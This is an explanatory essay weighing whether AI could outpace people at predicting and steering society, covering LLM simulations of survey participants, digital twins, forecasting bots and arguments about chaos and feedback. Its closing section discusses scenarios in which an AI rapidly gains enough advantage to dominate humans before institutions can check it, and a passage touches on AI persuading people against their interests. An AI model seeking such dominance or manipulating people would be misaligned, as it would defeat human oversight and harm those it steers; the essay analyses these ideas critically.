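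### Predicting what people will do

Researchers have also tested directly how well language models predict human behaviour, and the results depend heavily on whether the models are predicting a group or an individual. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Robb Willer and a colleague collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with more than 105,000 participants in total. A typical experiment shows some people a message and measures how far their average answer differs from that of people who didn't see it. The researchers had GPT-4 answer in the role of many imaginary participants and averaged its answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was no lower for studies unpublished when the model's training ended.

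A high correlation shows that the model got the order and relative sizes of the effects roughly right, but it can hide errors of scale. If a model predicts that three messages will raise support by 2, 4 and 6 points, and they actually raise it by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is still perfect. GPT-4's predictions tended to be too large. They were also considerably less accurate for a second set of studies, which tested many interventions side by side and included experiments in everyday settings.

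Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, predicts a person's next choice in a psychology experiment from the text of the experiment and the person's choices so far. The researchers trained an open language model further on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did.

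Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it resembles a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat a list of 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to always choose one particular option, but the model often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that didn't depend on understanding the task, much as a model meant to detect pneumonia can learn to recognise a hospital's X-ray machine instead.

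Another group, led by Sabrina Namazova, let Centaur produce whole series of choices without correcting it after each one, and its behaviour then differed systematically from people's. Den Haan's forecasting rules similarly looked better than they were because the usual test gave them the true value before every forecast. A shopkeeper who wants to know how a regular customer will react to a new layout has no recent choices in that layout to give the model.

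A digital twin is a model meant to predict how a particular person will respond across many situations. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The twins matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers. When asked again two weeks later, the participants repeated only about 81 per cent of their own answers, so the twins were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. Twins based only on age, sex and similar facts were 71 per cent as accurate.

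Matching people's answers is an easy test when most people agree. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 80 per cent of the time but doesn't help identify the people who will answer no. In 2025, a group that included Tianyi Peng and Olivier Toubia ran a harder test. They built twins from people's answers to about 500 earlier questions, ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins, and checked whether people who scored higher than others on a measure had twins that scored higher than other twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. The detailed personal data helped somewhat in telling people apart but did not noticeably improve predictions of the group's average.

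## Whether shortcuts would let an AI outpace humans

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people, and like those people they ignore nearly everything about the events they forecast. An AI might therefore overtake people without ever modelling society in full. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People succeed in society by exploiting regularities, without full models.
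2. Useful regularities remain that people have not found or cannot use.
3. An AI could find or use them faster than people can.
4. Doing so would give it a practical advantage.

Kaj Sotala gives the fullest statement in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (*Physica Scripta*, 2017). He takes capability to mean learning, from little data, which actions will best achieve one's goals. Neither an AI nor a person can calculate every possibility, so both have to rely on regularities. Sotala thinks an AI could do this with models much like a human expert's, as long as it learned more patterns and combined more of them at once.

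Sotala's main evidence comes from superforecasters. In the first year of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, they had an error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where constant guesses of 50 per cent score 0.5. They also forecast events 300 days away more accurately than the others forecast events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on this, so Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else. He infers that a person with a slightly larger mental model can predict much better. He may be right, but superforecasters were selected for forecasting well and could share information in teams, and they may have gained as much from using probabilities carefully as from larger models.

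People do get by on a few regularities, as the shopkeeper does with her three numbers, but they also rely on relationships and legal standing. Her supplier gives her credit because he has known her for ten years. She can sign a lease because the law recognises her, whereas an AI that predicted her sales perfectly would still need somebody to sign for it.

### Whether people have already found most of the regularities

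Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, agrees that people and machines cope with a complex world by compressing it. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), he argues that compression also limits them. Every simplified model differs from the world in unknown ways, and the resulting errors build up as forecasts extend further ahead. Beyond some point, more computing power no longer improves the forecast. Lawrence compares intelligence to precision in engineering, where machine tools long ago surpassed the human hand but will never be infinitely precise.

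How much longer a better model's forecasts stay useful depends on how their errors grow. Suppose a forecast is useless once its error reaches 10 per cent, and that a person's error starts at 1 per cent and an AI's at 0.1 per cent. If errors double every month, the person's forecast lasts 3.3 months and the AI's 6.6. If instead the person's error grows by one percentage point a month and the AI's by a tenth of a point, the person's forecast lasts nine months and the AI's 99. Doubling errors are typical of chaotic systems such as the weather. Errors grow steadily when a forecaster has slightly misjudged a trend, such as how fast a town is growing.

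Lawrence expects machine intelligence to level off far above ours, and he thinks it conceivable that machines with enough data can already predict our behaviour better than we can. He is mainly arguing against the idea of an AI that plans decades ahead with complete confidence.

Heninger and Johnson argue that an AI could not do much better than people at some tasks. People can be close to the best possible performance because a task is easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. Chaos can make a task this hard even for an AI with unlimited memory and computing power. They suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people over long periods. They accept that an AI could do much better than people at many other tasks.

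Critics of arguments from chaos reply that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, people should not be able to achieve much either. People do achieve a lot, so a sceptic has to make the stronger claim that people have already found nearly all the useful order in the world. That claim must also be consistent with the further progress that most people expect humanity to make.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos makes a powerful AI impossible, but Heninger and Johnson do not think that. The world could contain enough order for people to succeed but very little more for anything else to find. The critics are right that nobody has shown that few regularities remain to be found, but it doesn't follow that many do. Past progress also required new data as well as harder thinking. Sotala notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed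 better theories. They also needed weather stations and satellites, and an AI would need its own equivalents to find regularities that existing data don't contain.

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason to doubt that a clever newcomer would find many shortcuts. In *Irreducible Detail*, he points out that good theories often explain why prediction must stay difficult. An easy general method for predicting individual share prices would be worth a fortune, so few people can have one, and the patterns that remain must usually cost more to find than they earn. Hanson thinks that secret codes, future inventions and ecosystems are similar, because predicting their details takes a lot of specific knowledge. He believes that intelligence consists mostly of many specialised tools, each of which takes a lot of work to build, and therefore doubts that one small AI project could suddenly outpace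 everyone else.

This argument depends on how much it costs to look for patterns. Suppose a pattern in local demand for roof repairs would earn a builder $20,000, but an analyst would charge $50,000 to find it, so nobody looks. If an AI can find it for $500, the builder will pay, but so will his competitors, and the profit may not last. Cheaper analysis would therefore uncover some of what Hanson thinks is out of reach without giving any one user a lasting lead. A reader of his essay made a related distinction between limits that stay the same however clever people become, such as those in the physics of heat, and limits that move because each discovery changes the behaviour of everyone who learns of it, such as those in finance.

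These objections don't apply to regularities that people know but have no time to use. A caseworker with 300 families may know that a missed rent payment followed by a broken car often leads to eviction, but she can't check on every family each week, while a program with access to the right records could. One reader of Heninger and Johnson imagined an extreme case, an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually capable people, each working at a hundred times normal speed. It would be no better than people at predicting the path of a pinball, but it would do far more work.

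### Two tasks where people may be near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to the best possible performance in two areas, and that the irreducible error in both is high. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

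The near-draws of 2026 are consistent with people being near the limit. But the bots had been catching up fast with Metaculus's professionals, and the scores would also be close if the bots were in the middle of overtaking them. If people really are near the limit, the bots should now level off at or just above the professionals' score.

Disagreement between the bots and the professionals gives a further clue. For any given information, only one forecast minimises expected squared error, so two forecasters who had both reached the limit would give the same probabilities. If they are equally accurate but disagree, the average of their forecasts will beat them both. The saving in squared error is a quarter of the squared difference between them:

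saving = (difference)² / 4

If the bots' and professionals' forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging them lowers the error score by 0.01. Each side clearly beat the other on some questions, so they did disagree, and there must be some room for improvement. But 0.01 would be small compared with the 0.13 by which Metaculus's professionals beat a constant guess of 50 per cent.

The evidence on persuasion weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning more than their prediction. AI systems easily beat professional canvassers at raising donations, which could hardly have happened if trained people were near the limit of persuasion. But giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test, in which a language model tried to talk people into giving up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate without any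 prompting. A fair test would measure whether an AI can talk people into something that harms them, and researchers have good reasons not to run one.

The forecasting prediction will also be hard to settle, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not quantify "meaningfully". They admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that are too high or too low). A bot that beat humans only by being better calibrated might or might not count as meaningfully better.

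### How much better a forecaster could be

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) that AI has about a 70% chance of far surpassing the best human forecasters rather than leveling off near them.

Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecaster 30, professional superforecasters 35 and perfect foresight about 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. Nobody knows what the best possible AI would score, so Alexander guesses its lead over the best people from three other leads, which he calls anchors. He then considers an event that will happen but that a prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance, and asks what probability the AI implied by each anchor would assign to it.

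| Assumed size of the best possible AI's lead over people | AI's score | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines' lead over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander bases the chess anchor on the handicap that engines can overcome. They can now beat the best players after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three because engines may still be improving. Three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he gives the AI a lead of three times the gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus's professionals.

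A gain of 4 to 12 percentage points is more useful than it sounds. Suppose 100 markets all stand at 50 per cent, and an AI can divide them into 50 events with a 64 per cent chance and 50 with a 36 per cent chance. On average, 32 events from the likelier group and 18 from the other will happen. The AI's average forecast for the 50 events that happen is 54 per cent, which matches Alexander's lowest estimate. A trader who bought the likelier group at 50 cents per dollar of payout would expect to make 28 per cent on her money, until her purchases raised the price. To match the highest estimate, the AI would have to divide the events into groups with chances of about 75 and 25 per cent.

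All three anchors add something to the best human score, so the method could never have produced the answer that people are already at the limit. It estimates how large the headroom is if there is any. The result also depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. The figure of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers suggested 40 for messier conditions. With 50, Samotsvety is 15 points ahead of the professionals, and repeating that lead gives the 65 in the table. With 40, its lead is only 5 points, so the same method gives 45, and the chess anchor gives 55. (With 50, the chess anchor should give 95 on these rounded figures. Alexander doesn't show how he reached 85.)

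Chess is also a doubtful guide because a perfect player could in principle foresee every line of play. Any political event may depend partly on accidents that no forecaster could know about, and the strength of chess engines does not show how much. Alexander acknowledges that some of his reference points are guesses he worked out with help from AI, and that equal steps on his scale do not represent equal amounts of progress. He accepts that the true gain could be quite different.

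He also thinks a market price captures only part of the benefit, because an AI this good at forecasting might notice dangers nobody had thought to ask about, such as a new kind of pandemic. Noticing such dangers may be more valuable than gaining a few points on a known question, but his anchors don't measure it.

### Quick feedback and slow feedback

Within hours, AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person, because it could play against itself and get each result immediately. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle: better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took over two decades, since developers had to keep each round of practice safe. They expect experiments on economic policy or whole organisations to face similar limits, because societies won't and shouldn't let an AI run such experiments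 freely.

Some of the delay comes from waiting for results rather than from caution. Suppose a city wants to know whether a monthly phone call from a caseworker reduces a family's risk of eviction over the next year from 6 per cent to 5. To have a good chance of detecting so small a difference, the city needs about 8,000 families who get the calls and 8,000 who don't. An AI could design the experiment in a minute but would still have to wait a year for the results. An online shop with 100,000 visitors a day would need only about four hours to detect the same difference in the share of visitors who buy something. An AI's advantage is therefore likely to appear early in areas such as advertising and pricing, where it can practise almost as it would in a game.

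In an early draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala replied that feedback doesn't require live practice. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They predict the grandmaster's next move, check it against the actual move, and work out what they missed. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, emails and online forums, and it could study a vast number of them at once. Developers train language models similarly, by having them predict the next word of existing text, and the results largely support his argument.

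But a record shows only what happened after the choice somebody made, so an AI that learns from it can make the same mistake as the councillor with the library. If job applicants who asked for more money got more, asking may have worked, or they may already have had other offers. The AI can't tell unless the records include those offers or somebody varies the requests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not in any document.

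Old records can also contain clues that won't be available when a prediction is needed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the American company Epic built to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That was a real sign of sepsis, but it was no use for an early warning because doctors prescribe the antibiotics after they suspect sepsis.

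Sotala also expects AI to need less data than people. Some people learn much faster than others from the same experience, perhaps partly because they can hold more in mind at once. The width of the birth canal and the energy that neurons use limit human brains, and he sees no reason why the benefits of faster learning should end at exactly those limits. This argument is persuasive about brains, but it doesn't help with the evictions. The 16,000 families are needed to separate the effect of the calls from chance, and a cleverer analyst would face the same chance variation. She could use fewer families only if she already knew something else relevant to the answer.

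### Steering and rivals

An agent that can keep intervening doesn't have to see far ahead. In the draft of the paper, Sotala accepts that no AI could draw up a master plan that covers every contingency. Experts at most games can't plan a win from the first move either, but they react to each new position better than novices do. Sotala also cites Tetlock's example of superforecasters, who have shown no ability to foresee shocks like the attacks of 11 September 2001 but can forecast what follows, such as whether the United States will threaten military action.

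Suppose an error doubles every day, and an agent can push it back to one unit whenever it checks. If the agent checks daily, the error never exceeds two units. If it checks every ten days, the error reaches 1,024. The agent that checks daily needs to predict only one day ahead. Sometimes control requires even less foresight. A pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, and nobody has to predict which way it would have fallen.

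This weakens the argument from chaos, but the agent still needs access as well as intelligence. It has to see the error soon after it arises and have the power to correct it. A central bank controls interest rates but learns about inflation weeks late. An AI that advises the bank can't correct errors unless the bank acts on its advice.

Other people may also be trying to steer the same system. A reader of Heninger and Johnson observed that controllers with tighter feedback loops can cancel a clever agent's influence even if they are much less clever. A company trying to turn a town against a new railway may have an excellent model of local opinion, but a councillor who talks to voters every day can answer each rumour before it spreads. The company can overcome this by adjusting its campaign as it goes, but the outcome then depends on who responds faster and who has more money.

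Rivals can also make themselves unpredictable. If a footballer tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot a penalty left or right, even the cleverest goalkeeper will guess the side correctly only half the time. Randomness removes the advantage of better prediction, but not other advantages, such as longer arms.

Where rivals can't do any of this, a small advantage can add up. An AI with a 54 per cent chance of winning each of a series of independent contests has a 79 per cent chance of winning most of 101 contests, and more than a 99 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001. A firm that makes thousands of small trades or bids could benefit greatly from an edge of this size, but a government making a single decision about a war could not. Repetition also gives competitors time to copy whatever works, as investors did with published patterns in share returns.

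An AI's human competitors will probably have AI too. Sotala's draft sets aside what other AI systems would exist by the time a very capable one arrived, although some of them could help people detect it and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor make this central by comparing AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. They acknowledge that chess is an awkward case for them, because a person playing alongside a chess engine can hardly do better than accept its moves. Their view depends on chess being unusual, and they think it is, since few social tasks require long, fast calculation.

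### Whether a computer could model a complex system at all

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, make a much stronger claim in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that engineers would need a mathematical model of the brain and nervous system, which produce human intelligence, to build a machine with general intelligence. This system is complex in a demanding sense, because its parts and their interactions keep changing, it depends on its surroundings, and its past behaviour is not a representative sample of its future behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics can describe such systems only partially, and never well enough for a computer to reproduce what they do. They think the same is true of societies, so a machine could not master social life either.

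If Landgrebe and Smith are right, an AI could never become capable enough to use the unused regularity, however much of it there is. But people manage to live in society without an adequate mathematical model of it. They could answer that people are also complex systems and can adapt in ways that a computer cannot. This answer needs independent support, since the dispute is about whether computers can adapt.

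Engineers can also produce an ability without understanding it. Nobody wrote down a theory of how people recognise faces or judge a position in Go before training networks to do so. Landgrebe and Smith accept that trained networks can be useful, but expect them to fail outside the kind of data they learned from. They devote a chapter of their book to arguing that machines will not master human language, which is hard to maintain now that language models can hold long conversations on almost any subject. The live forecasting results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's view, though they could reply that those forecasts reach only weeks or months ahead, too short a time for a society's patterns to change much.

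A weaker version of their argument is more plausible. Societies change in ways that don't show up in old data, and models that fit the past then fail, as Google's flu system did. This makes some forecasts unreliable whether a person or an AI makes them. It gives people an advantage over AI only if people notice the changes and adapt sooner.

### Modest superiority, large superiority and dominance

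People who disagree about whether AI will "outpace" humans often mean different things by the word. Modest superiority means doing some social tasks, such as forecasting elections or setting prices, somewhat better than the best people. Large superiority means a wide lead across most tasks that matter in society. Dominance means that an AI, or whoever controls it, could get its way even if everyone else worked together to stop it. Each level requires stronger premises than the one before.

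| | Regularities that people don't yet use | Speed of finding or using them | Practical advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest superiority | Some, in the tasks concerned | Faster where data are plentiful | Small gains, or many of them |
| Large superiority | Many, in most important areas | Faster even where feedback is slow | Large against people without similar AI |
| Dominance | Enough to outweigh everyone else's knowledge and resources | Faster than rivals can respond | Lasting, against rivals who use AI too |

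Alexander's lowest estimate would be enough for modest superiority at forecasting. Even his highest would not establish large superiority, because a government also has to choose good policies and persuade people to carry them out. Lawrence's and Heninger's limits matter little for modest superiority, since an AI can forecast next month better than people do without being able to forecast ten years ahead. They matter more for an AI that has to make a long-term plan it cannot correct later.

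Whether an AI could dominate humans depends crucially on how fast it improves. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* examines the case philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even hours, which would leave existing institutions no time to check it. Sotala's early draft likewise called a takeover within days or weeks plausible. The abstract of his revised paper leaves this out and claims only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. If the change took ten years instead, other companies and governments would have time to build similar systems, and the AI would need an advantage over those systems as well as over people.
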